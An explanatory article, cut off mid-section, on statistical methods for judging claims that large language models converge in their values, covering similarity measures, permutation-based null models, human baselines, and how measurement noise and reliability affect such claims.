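# Null models and human reference distributions for claims of AI value convergence

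## What a claim of value convergence measures

Value convergence is the hypothesis that large language models come to favour the same things even when different companies build them. Researchers test it by giving many models the same choices or questions, turning each model's answers into a list of numbers, and calculating how closely the lists agree. Since early 2025 several groups have reported close agreement, and one has reported that agreement grows as models become more capable. If they are right, a fault in the values of one company's model is probably present in its competitors' models too, so using several suppliers offers little protection against it.

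A high similarity score can arise for uninteresting reasons, though. Nearly every respondent, human or machine, prefers a fall in world poverty to an asteroid strike, so a survey full of such pairs will make any two respondents look alike. People also resemble one another, often closely. Whether a score of 0.8 counts as convergence therefore depends on what it is compared with, and researchers have used very different comparisons, or none.

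### From answers to a value profile

All of these studies start from a value profile, a list of numbers showing how strongly one model or person favours each value, outcome or answer. Researchers build these profiles from pairwise choices, questionnaires or dilemmas.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a model make pairwise choices. They gave it two descriptions of the state of the world and asked which implied state it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. Their 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They presented each selected pair in both orders, because a model with no strong preference often picks "A" (or "B") regardless of which outcome has that label. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split.

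The next step is to fit scores to the choices. The researchers used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which treats the appeal of each outcome x as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0 and both have variance 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages come as close as possible to the observed ones. The resulting means are the model's elicited utilities: scores fitted to its choices between pairs of outcomes, so that preferred outcomes score higher. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, but in the version of the paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference Mazeika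 and colleagues needed only 8,965 of them. The utilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly predicted 92% of its choices on pairs held back from the fitting.

Questionnaires and dilemmas give shorter profiles. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave both to ten models, five American and five Chinese, and to 47 people. In their questionnaire, the standard PVQ-40, respondents rate how much they resemble the people in 40 short portraits, which yields a score for each of ten basic values, such as security, power and benevolence. For the dilemmas, they took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, had two language models write possible responses, and arranged these into 15,000 multiple-choice questions in which each option expresses a different value. A respondent's dilemma profile is the share of choices that went to each value, minus the 10% that random picking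 would give. Questionnaire and dilemma profiles of the same respondents correlate at only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so two models can match on one instrument and differ on the other.

Even a well-fitted profile captures less than the word "values" suggests, because some of a model's rankings change with context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) repeated the utility fitting on five models and 50 outcomes, posing the choices both as bare questions and within tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. A model's rankings in two contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

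The utilities also may not motivate models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven models that winning a writing competition would bring about an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models name their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, so the utilities do predict some behaviour. It is safest to read a value profile as a record of choices, without assuming what produced them.

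### Comparing two profiles

Suppose two models, A and B, choose between every pair of five outcomes, which makes ten pairs. The utilities below are invented. The last two columns give the share of the ten pairs that each outcome wins if the model always picks the outcome with the higher utility.

| Outcome | Utility for A | Utility for B | Share of wins, A | Share of wins, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
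| An asteroid devastates Earth | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| You become a fry cook | −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| You receive a kayak | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| You receive $500,000 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Global poverty falls by 10% | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Cosine similarity treats each profile as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). The products of the two utilities in each row add up to 9 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 9 = 16. The squared utilities in each profile add up to 20, so the cosine is 16 / (√20 × √20) = 0.8.

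Pearson correlation is the cosine calculated after subtracting each profile's mean. Both means are zero here, so it is also 0.8. If we add 2 to each of B's utilities, the cosine drops to 16 / √(20 × 40), about 0.57, but the Pearson correlation stays at 0.8. This is a practical problem for elicited utilities, because choices between pairs reveal only differences in utility. Adding a constant to every utility changes no predicted choice, so the cosine depends on where the researcher puts zero. Trhlik and colleagues dealt with this by including a "no change" outcome and fixing its utility at zero.

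Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, uses only the order of the outcomes and ignores the sizes. A gives the five outcomes the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and B gives them 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, with 1 as the worst. The squared differences add up to 8, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.6.

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between two probability distributions, so we calculate it from shares instead of utilities. We first average the two columns of shares, which gives 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. We then measure how far each model is from that average by adding up share × log₂(share / average share). The sum for A is 0.1 × log₂(0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(1.5), or about 0.075, and the sum for B is the same. The divergence is the mean of the two sums, also about 0.075, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

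These models rank the job, the kayak and the money in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is still 0.8. The asteroid and the fall in poverty contribute 18 to the dot product, and the other items contribute −2, for a total of 16.

### The result in *Utility Engineering*

The best-known claim of convergence comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They elicited utilities from 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and computed the cosine similarity between the utilities of each pair. They plotted the similarities in a grid, ordering the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Pairs of higher-scoring models tended to have more similar utilities. The researchers named this pattern "utility convergence" and reported that it holds across model families.

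Mazeika and colleagues also quantified the trend. For each model, they took the four models nearest to it in MMLU score, computed the standard deviation of the group's utilities for each outcome, and averaged over all the outcomes. In the conference version, they report a correlation of −0.976 between this spread and MMLU score, meaning that the spread tended to be smaller among more capable models.

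That correlation is striking but probably somewhat inflated. Adjacent groups share most of their members, which smooths the curve as a moving average would, and noisier answers from weaker models would also make the spread fall as capability rises. The models are also not independent. The grid in the conference version includes 21 models from four developers. Of the six most capable, three are Llama 3 models from Meta and two are versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so some of the agreement among the most capable models is between models from the same family.

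Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the cause is pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Developers' collections overlap heavily. They argue that models' internal descriptions of the world tend to grow alike with scale, and that their evaluations may do the same, but they do not test this hypothesis. The models on their list are chat models, which have also been trained in how to behave, and Huang and colleagues credit that later training for the uniformity in their own data. Neither group compared the chat models with the pre-trained models behind them, which would help to separate the two explanations.

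The paper includes baselines, but for results other than convergence. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to a simulated respondent that picks "A" or "B" at random, to show that the utilities capture more than noise. Those utilities predicted 50.3% of held-out choices, compared with 92.0% for utilities fitted to GPT-4o. An appendix compares randomly generated utilities with the profiles of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in different languages, wordings and layouts, to show that a model's agreement with itself is not due to chance.

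For political values, the researchers had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer in the role of more than 30 politicians and party averages. The simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlate at 0.98, and the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13, so the method can detect disagreement. But these are one model's simulations of politicians, and they don't show how far the real ones would differ. Neither the main text nor the appendices compare the convergence result with a shuffled baseline or a sample of real people.

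The conference version adds a caution that utilities from different models are "not perfectly comparable", because each model judges an outcome against its own beliefs about the present. For example, a model that believed cancer was already cured would give a low utility to the news of a cure. The researchers saw little such distortion in practice, but they recommend a common starting point for future comparisons.

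### Level, trend and comparison

The word "convergence" covers three claims that can be true or false separately.

The claim about level is that models are similar. On the dilemmas used by Huang and colleagues, every pair of models correlates at 0.99 or above. On the questionnaire, most pairs exceed 0.85, with Google's Gemini as the exception at an average of 0.70. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found lower figures with a more demanding method, in which 20 models from ten providers chose between tasks and then started work on the one they chose. Rank correlations between models had a median of about 0.79 across ten types of question. Across nine sectors of paid work, they were typically around 0.5 to 0.6, and several pairs were near zero or slightly negative. How similar models are therefore depends heavily on what they are asked. Correlations over nine or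 ten categories are imprecise, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.5 is too large to ignore.

The claim about trend, which *Utility Engineering* is known for, is that models become more similar as they become more capable. A trend doesn't establish how similar the models are. Cosines could climb from 0.1 to 0.4 while the models still differed a great deal, and models that agreed at 0.99 at every size would show no trend. On the work tasks, Wang and colleagues found that capable models tended to resemble each other, as did weak models, so similarity did not rise steadily with capability. Their set of models extends past the *Utility Engineering* grid, which ends at GPT-4o, and they ranked the models on an index other than MMLU because many current models score near the top of MMLU.

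Models can also become more like one another without becoming more like people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different developers weigh moral considerations in systematically different ways, and that more capable models differ more from a human baseline. The sample of questions and responses was small.

Testing the comparative claim, that models resemble one another more than people do, requires human answers to the same questions. Huang and colleagues have such answers, and the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of that range is noise, because each person answered a little over 100 dilemmas, while most models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings. Wang and colleagues had no human baseline, which they list as a limitation.

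### Null models and human reference distributions

The similarity score behind a claim of value convergence can be compared with a null model and with a human reference distribution. A null model is a stated account of how the data would look if the effect were absent, and the range of similarity scores it produces is the null distribution. This comparison shows whether the score exceeds what chance, or some other uninteresting process, would give. A human reference distribution is the range of similarity scores among people, or groups of people, who answered the same questions. It shows whether the score would be remarkable between two people. A score can exceed chance and still be unremarkable in this sense. For example, two strangers who both dread asteroid strikes are far more alike than two random lists of numbers, but we would not say that their values had converged.

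Researchers often build a null distribution with a permutation test. They shuffle labels in the real data that would be interchangeable if the effect were absent, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that match or exceed the observed score, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as evidence against the null model. In the five-outcome example, 8 of the 120 possible orderings of B's utilities give a cosine of at least 0.8, so p is 0.067, just above the threshold. A large p-value does not prove the null model right, because a small sample can produce one even when the null model is wrong.

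What a shuffling test measures depends on which labels it shuffles. A test in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) shuffles the names of ten values 10,000 times to check whether models and people agree about which values shift when the respondent's persona changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) shuffles group membership instead. Its test pools 12 models with 25 physicians, who serve as the human reference, splits them at random into groups of 12 and 25, and compares the average Jensen-Shannon divergence within each group. The real groups differed by 0.0137, and 69% of the random splits produced a difference at least as large, so the data give no good evidence that the models are more or less uniform than the physicians.

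A null model can also be too easy to beat. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) claims that different models give much the same answers to open-ended requests. One baseline was the similarity between answers to different requests, where the median cosine between text embeddings was about 0.11. Any two writers who answer the same request on topic and in its language will exceed that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the claim and proposes a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

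A content-matched null is a null model that preserves what any sensible respondent would share, such as topic and obvious answers, and randomizes only the rest. For the two models in the table, this null would take the asteroid and the fall in poverty as given and compare the models only on the three outcomes in between, where their correlation is −1.

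## How much similarity chance produces

In the simplest null model, two value profiles are independent, so knowing what model A favours doesn't help predict what model B favours. Even so, their similarity scores are rarely exactly zero, and on some measures they are routinely above 0.9.

### Shuffling the labels

The shuffled-label test is a permutation test that shuffles the names of the outcomes. In the five-outcome example, A and B had a cosine similarity of 0.8. We keep A's utilities where they are and deal B's five utilities out again at random among the outcomes. One such shuffle swaps B's utilities for the asteroid (−3) and the kayak (0). The products of the two models' utilities then add up to 7 instead of 16, and the cosine falls to 7/20, or 0.35. We note that score, shuffle again, and carry on until we have K shuffled scores. The p-value is

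p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at or above the observed score) / (K + 1).

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) use this form in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The paper is about the inner workings of neural networks, but its method also applies to value profiles. The added 1s count the observed arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. Without them, a test in which no shuffle reached the observed score would give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With 999 random shuffles of the five outcomes, we would expect about 66 to reach 0.8. The p-value would then be 67/1,000, which matches the 0.067 from the full list of orderings.

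The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the profiles were unrelated, every pairing of B's utilities with the outcomes would have been as likely as the one that occurred. When this assumption holds, unrelated profiles produce a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, whatever the similarity measure.

A list of outcomes can easily violate the assumption. Suppose 500 outcomes consist of 50 topics with ten near-identical outcomes in each, and both models give the same utility to everything within a topic. The models have in effect answered 50 questions, but a free shuffle treats them as having answered 500. The correlation between two unrelated models would then vary about three times as much as the shuffles suggest, and the test would raise far too many false alarms. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues call for restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping, which here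 would mean moving each topic's ten utilities as a block. (Shuffling only within topics is a different restriction, useful for discounting agreement about the topics themselves.)

### How large a chance correlation gets

For the Pearson correlation we can work out the spread without shuffling anything. Subtract each profile's mean and rescale it so that its squares add up to 1. The correlation is then the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ. Over all shuffles, bᵢ² averages 1/n, where n is the number of items. The product of two different entries, bᵢbⱼ, averages −1/(n(n−1)), slightly below zero because the entries sum to zero. The variance of the correlation is therefore

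1/n + 1/(n(n−1)) = 1/(n−1),

and its standard deviation is 1/√(n−1). This is exact for any two profiles, and it covers Spearman's rank correlation too, which is a Pearson correlation between ranks. The last column below is approximate and assumes that neither profile has a few extreme entries.

| Items in the profile | Standard deviation of shuffled correlations | Level that 5% of shuffles exceed |
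|---|---|---|
| 10 basic values | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 15 demographic groups | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 140 moral statements | 0.085 | 0.14 |
| 500 outcomes | 0.045 | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.5 between two ten-value profiles can thus easily arise by chance, while a correlation of 0.1 over 500 outcomes is unlikely to. With a list as long as the one Mazeika and colleagues used, even very weak similarity exceeds what chance would usually produce. Huang and colleagues found questionnaire correlations above 0.85 between most of their models, which is well above what chance would usually produce with ten values.

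### The trouble with uncentred cosines

Questionnaire ratings are all positive, and this alone makes their cosines large. If two profiles have the same mean M and the same standard deviation S, and r is their Pearson correlation, then

cosine = (M² + S²r) / (M² + S²).

If two respondents' ratings each have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, which are ordinary figures on a scale from 1 to 6, their cosine similarity is (12.25 + r)/13.25, where r is the correlation between the ratings. Shuffling the ratings brings r to zero on average, so the expected cosine is about 0.92. Two respondents with exactly opposite priorities (r = −1) would still score 0.85.

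*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports value scores for eight open models on the PVQ-40, the same questionnaire that Huang and colleagues used. Qwen3-30B gave the top rating of 6 to five of the ten values and averaged 5.3, while GPT-OSS-120B averaged 2.5. The cosine between their profiles is 0.90, only slightly above the average of 0.88 after shuffling. Their Pearson correlation is 0.22, well within one standard deviation of zero.

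The chance level also depends on how widely respondents spread their ratings. If the standard deviation in the formula drops from 1 to 0.5, the expected cosine rises from 0.92 to 0.98. If larger models used a narrower part of the scale, their cosines would therefore rise even if their agreement about priorities did not change. Subtracting each profile's mean before computing the cosine removes this problem.

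### Drawing random utilities instead

Some researchers build the null distribution by drawing each utility independently from a chosen distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero, and comparing these random profiles with real ones. For the Pearson correlation, this gives the same mean and standard deviation as shuffling, because independent draws are already in random order.

The choice of null model can decide the result when similarity is measured by cosine. Random utilities centred on zero give a chance level of zero, while shuffling real ratings gives a chance level that depends on those ratings. The cosine of 0.90 between Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-120B would look extraordinary against the first baseline.

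The two methods also differ when a profile has one extreme entry. Suppose two models rate ten outcomes, and both rate one catastrophe far below the rest. One shuffle in ten pairs the two extreme ratings and produces a correlation near 1, so a high observed correlation gets a p-value of about 0.1. Utilities drawn from a normal distribution would almost never include such an extreme value, so the same observed correlation would get a p-value near zero. Shuffling is safer here because it keeps the extreme ratings. A random draw makes more sense when the researcher has a definite idea of how a respondent without values would answer, such as picking "A" or "B" by coin toss.

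The methods are equivalent when a study's design fixes the set of scores in advance. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, scored from −4 to +4. Each column had to hold a set number of statements, with 8 in each end column and 28 in the middle one. Each completed sort is therefore a rearrangement of the same 140 scores, so shuffling one sort is the same as drawing a new one at random. The scores also average zero by design, which makes the cosine equal to the Pearson correlation. Two random sorts would correlate above 0.14 only about 5% of the time.

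### From pairs to groups of models

Claims of convergence usually cover many models at once. The simplest summary is the mean pairwise correlation, the average over all m(m−1)/2 pairs of m models. Researchers who work with rankings often report Kendall's W instead. To calculate it, add up the ranks that each item received from all the models, and call the total for item i Rᵢ. Then

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

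where R̄ is the average of the totals. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical. It is 0 if every item ends up with the same total. Without ties, it relates to the mean pairwise rank correlation r̄ by

W = (1 + (m−1)r̄) / m.

Random rankings have an r̄ of zero on average, so their expected W is 1/m. That is 0.5 for two models, 0.33 for three and 0.125 for eight. A W of 0.4 would be close to the chance average for three models and far above the chance average for eight.

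For the eight questionnaire profiles just mentioned, W is 0.65 after the usual correction for ties, and the mean pairwise correlation is about 0.6. Eight random rankings of ten values would produce a W above roughly 0.23 only 5% of the time. These models clearly share an ordering. Seven of the eight put power last, and benevolence, self-direction and universalism have the highest rank totals.

Correlations between pairs of models are not independent observations, so a standard test that treats them as independent will overstate how precisely the average is known. The 21 models in the *Utility Engineering* grid form 210 pairs, and one unusual model affects 20 of them. The correlations also constrain one another. If A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must correlate at 0.62 or more. The remedy is to shuffle each model's whole profile independently, recompute every pair, and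 record one average per shuffle. The resulting p-value still applies only to the models in the study. It doesn't show whether another model would agree with them, especially if many of the tested models come from the same developer.

When a study compares few models on few items, chance alone can produce high correlations. *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies* (2026) compares how three small models rank 15 demographic groups. The correlation between two random rankings of 15 groups has a standard deviation of 0.27 and exceeds 0.44 about 5% of the time. The mean correlation across the three pairs of models would have a standard deviation of 0.27/√3, or 0.15, and would exceed about 0.27 (a Kendall's W of about 0.51) 5% of the time. At least one of the three pairs would exceed 0.44 about 14% of the time, so the best-matched pair would need a correlation of roughly 0.55 to meet the same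 5% threshold.

Rankings can also agree about the top of the list by chance. If three rankings of 15 groups are random, there is a 47% chance that at least one group appears in all three top fives, though only a 1 in 225 chance that all three put the same group first. A few favoured groups in common would therefore be weak evidence, while three nearly identical orderings of all 15 groups could not plausibly be luck.

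### When the chance level rises with model size

A constant chance level can raise every similarity score without creating a trend, but one that rises with model size can by itself make models appear to converge. Gröger and colleagues found this problem in research on representations, the lists of numbers a neural network produces for each picture or piece of text it processes. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, the representations of different networks grow more alike as the networks scale up, even when one network processes images and the other processes text.

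Much of the evidence came from measures whose chance level depends on the size of the network. One, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. For unrelated networks, its expected value is above zero and grows roughly with d/n, the length of each representation divided by the number of inputs. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues re-examined, this ratio ran from 0.19 to 8. Wider networks therefore got higher scores even when they were unrelated. A measure based on nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level, k/(n−1), where k is the number of neighbours considered. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01.

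Depth inflated the scores further because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 30 layers each provide 900 opportunities for a chance match. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated networks with 2 to 128 layers, and the best match rose with the number of layers. Correcting each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum did not remove this inflation. They had to apply the same shuffle to all the layers, recompute the maximum for each shuffle, and compare the observed maximum with those shuffled maxima.

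They then turned each raw score into a calibrated score. If τ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, with the observed score included among them, and the measure has a maximum of 1, then

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

For the ten-value ratings with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 1, τ is about 0.966, so calibration turns a cosine of 0.95 into 0 and a cosine of 0.98 into about 0.41. Pearson correlations give the same result for the second pair: τ is 0.55 and the pair's correlation is 0.735, which also becomes about 0.41. The results match because calibration removes the distortion that the positive ratings caused in the cosines.

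Across 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, calibration removed most of the trend for measures of overall geometry. The correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more similar in which inputs they place close together, but that there is little evidence of similarity in the overall layout.

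*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of that conclusion. The neighbour measure differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring exact distances. To separate these differences, the paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, and counts the links that two networks share. Under the same calibration, agreement on links generally grew with capability, as agreement on neighbours did. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. Calibration therefore leaves agreement at both scales about which inputs belong together, but much less agreement about how far apart they are.

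Both papers studied representations and neither measured what any model favours, so their method could be used to study values, but their results are not evidence of value convergence. At most, the results bear on the cause that Mazeika and colleagues proposed, which is that models' evaluations grow alike because their internal representations of the world do.

Reporting only the closest of several matches exaggerates how similar two models are. A researcher who compares two unrelated models on ten independent topics has about a 40% chance of finding at least one correlation significant at the 5% level. With ten outcomes per topic, the highest of the ten correlations would average about 0.5.

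Some similarity measures also include a maximisation step that raises the scores chance produces. Procrustes similarity, one of the scores Zheng and colleagues use, rotates the human structure to fit the model's as closely as possible, then correlates the two. Because the rotation maximises the fit and the human scores average zero, the result cannot be negative, although Zheng and colleagues interpret negative values as a systematically different organisation and values near zero as weak correspondence. Unrelated structures with three dimensions and 140 statements would score roughly 0.1, which matters a good deal when interpreting a score of 0.15 but little when the score is 0.8.

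### A shuffling test on values

The persona test in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* applies this method to value data. The researchers told seven models to answer as a man, a woman, a young adult, someone over 80, a right-winger, a left-winger, or a person with or without a university education. For each persona, they measured how far each of the ten values moved from the model's ordinary profile, then averaged the movements over the models. They calculated the corresponding differences between groups of people using 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey. With eight personas and ten values, this gave one list of 80 numbers for the models and another for people.

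The mean was subtracted from every profile beforehand, so the cosine between the two lists is not inflated by ratings that are all positive. The value names were shuffled separately within each persona.

| Source of the model profiles | Observed cosine | Standard deviation of shuffled cosines | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-item questionnaire | 0.586 | 0.137 | below 0.0001 |
| 21-item questionnaire | 0.497 | 0.130 | below 0.0001 |
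| Probability of ready-made replies | 0.007 | 0.113 | 0.957 |

The last row uses a different measure of values, based on the probability that a model assigns to prewritten replies to everyday queries. On this measure, the models' movements have no detectable relation to the human ones. The null distributions are about as wide as theory predicts. Eight separate shuffles of ten values, with each persona weighted equally, would give a width of 1/√72, or 0.118.

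Exchangeability is doubtful here because the ten values are related. The theory behind the questionnaire arranges them in a circle, in which neighbours such as stimulation and hedonism tend to rise and fall together. Shuffling separates these neighbours, which probably makes the null distribution too narrow. Still, if the ten values behaved like only four independent ones, the standard deviation would be about 0.20 and the observed 0.586 would be almost three standard deviations above zero, so the result for the 40-item questionnaire appears to hold despite this problem.

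However, it compares people with an average across models, which hides differences between the models. Individual models' cosines with the human data range from 0.18 to 0.60. If the null distribution for a single model is about as wide as the one for the average, the two lowest cosines, for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-120B, are within the range that chance produces.

The study also measures agreement among the models as the share that moved in the majority direction for each persona and value. This share averages 73% for the 40-item questionnaire and 67% for the reply probabilities. If each model moved up or down by coin toss, the average would still be 66%, because at least four of seven models must always be in the majority. Coin tosses would also make at least six of the seven agree in 10 of the 80 cases on average. The actual count was 29 for the questionnaire and 14 for the reply probabilities.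 The models therefore tend to move together on the questionnaire more than chance would produce, while their agreement on the reply probabilities is close to chance.

### What a rejection establishes

When a shuffled-label test rejects its null model, we conclude that the two profiles are related, but the p-value does not measure how closely. Over 500 outcomes, a correlation of 0.1 gives a p-value of about 0.01, even though one profile accounts for only 1% of the variation in the other.

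Shuffling also leaves the source of the relation open. Suppose two models share only the ability to tell good news from bad. Both give a utility of +1 to the good half of the 500 outcomes and −1 to the bad half, and each then adds its own unrelated preferences with a standard deviation of 1. Their profiles will correlate at about 0.5, eleven standard deviations above the shuffled average. No feasible number of shuffles would produce a correlation that high, even though the models' other preferences are unrelated.

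When we rank the ten values by the reply probabilities of each of the same eight open models without a persona, Kendall's W is 0.62, almost as high as the 0.65 from the questionnaire, and both are far above chance. But within a single model, the questionnaire and reply rankings correlate at only 0.31 on average, so a model's ranking on one instrument is usually closer to other models' rankings on that instrument than to its own ranking on the other.

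Some of the similarity between the models' scores on the replies may come from length. The score for a reply adds up a penalty for every word, and all the models score the same texts, so a value whose replies run long tends to get a low score from every model. Using the average per word instead lowered the correlation with the questionnaire from 0.31 to −0.04, which shows that length affects these profiles. A shuffled-label test would count that shared penalty as agreement about values.

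## Measurement noise and answering habits

Random error in the answers makes two value profiles look less alike than they are, while habits unrelated to values, such as picking whichever option comes first, can make them look more alike. Either effect may change with model size, and so create a false trend in similarity scores or hide a real one.

### How noise lowers similarity

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measured profile that would recur if we repeated the measurement. At a reliability of 0.4, two measurements of the same profile correlate at only about 0.4, even though the model has not changed.

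Random errors widen the spread of both profiles. If the errors in A's profile are unrelated to those in B's, they add nothing on average to the covariance, so the correlation shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability A × reliability B).

Suppose every pair of models has a true similarity of 0.8, and reliability is 0.4 for weak models and 0.9 for capable ones. Two weak models would then score 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, two capable models 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and a weak and a capable model 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.48. Arranged in a grid by capability, these scores would rise towards one corner, as the scores in *Utility Engineering* do, even though the capable models' values are no closer to each other than the weak models' values are.

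In the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fits the choices of larger models better. Larger models also choose more decisively, and their preferences rarely form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x), with a probability below 1% for the largest models. All of these results would follow if weaker models' answers were noisier.

But a profile can be reliable even when the fit is poor. With 8,965 pairs, each outcome appears in about 36 comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times in each order, which gives roughly 700 answers per outcome. With that many answers, even quite erratic ones can average out to a stable profile.

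### Testing the noise explanation

If true similarity is constant and noise alone produces the rise in observed similarity, the weak models' reliability can be no higher than the ratio of the two observed scores, because the capable models' reliability is at most 1. For a rise from 0.32 to 0.72, that ratio is 0.44. We can test this by measuring each weak model twice and correlating the two profiles. If a weak model's profiles correlate at 0.9, noise alone can't explain the trend.

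A researcher who has already collected the data can use the split-half method instead: divide the comparisons at random into two halves, fit a profile to each, and correlate them. Each half contains less data than the whole, so the result needs adjusting. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over K measurements as

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the reliability of one. If the halves correlate at 0.6, the full profile has a reliability of 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. By the same formula, raising reliability from 0.4 to 0.9 takes about 14 repetitions.

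Mazeika and colleagues repeated some measurements at different sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and the profiles correlated above 0.99. But they ran this check on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the noise explanation is about much weaker models.

Other evidence suggests that noise is small in models of moderate size. *Value Entanglement* (2026) had models repeatedly rate the morality of the same items on a scale from −10 to 10. It included three Qwen2.5 models from the *Utility Engineering* list, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The reliability of their average ratings was 0.99 or 1.00 and did not rise with model size. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the models' questionnaire scores correlated at 0.965 or more between runs. Ratings are not pairwise choices, and the *Utility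 Engineering* list includes models as small as half a billion parameters, so noise may still lower the scores of the smallest models. Noise is a less likely explanation for a trend among models above 7 billion parameters.

Reliability also depends on the topic. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compared answers across rewordings, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Large models were at least as consistent as the 165 people in the study, but they were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Noise therefore lowers similarity most on controversial topics, where agreement would be most informative.

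### Where the correction fails

If we know the reliabilities, we can reverse the formula to recover the true correlation, which here is 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8. Statisticians call this correction for attenuation. In practice we must estimate the reliabilities, and dividing by an estimate near zero gives absurd results.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two measures of how hard each picture in a standard image collection is for a neural network to learn. They used two training runs and calculated the correlation separately within each of 100 classes of about 500 pictures. In 70 of the classes, the corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1. This can also happen when reliability is moderate. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), one variant of the correction produced correlations above 1 in 42% of resamples for a measure with a reliability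 of 0.66.

One remedy is to cut impossible values back to 1 or −1, as *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does. Li and Ni simulated this with 50 items, a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2. The mean squared error was 0.12 without correction and 0.52 with correction and the cut. They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper confidence bounds instead of the estimates. With 500 items, this rule more than halved the error. With 50 items, at least one reliability failed the test in 87% of simulations, so the rule left the correlation uncorrected. Correction is therefore realistic for a list of 500 outcomes, but not for a ten-value profile with low reliability, which has too few entries.

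The formula also assumes that the two profiles have unrelated errors. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two measures correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run. In a simulation, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimate by 0.15. Two models that answer identically worded questions in the same order may share errors too, and no reliability correction removes them. A researcher can avoid the problem by correlating model A's answers to one wording of the questions with model B's answers to another.

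### One ordering or several

Correction for attenuation assumes that a model has one true profile and that any deviation from it is noise. If a model has several profiles, its average profile may not describe any of them.

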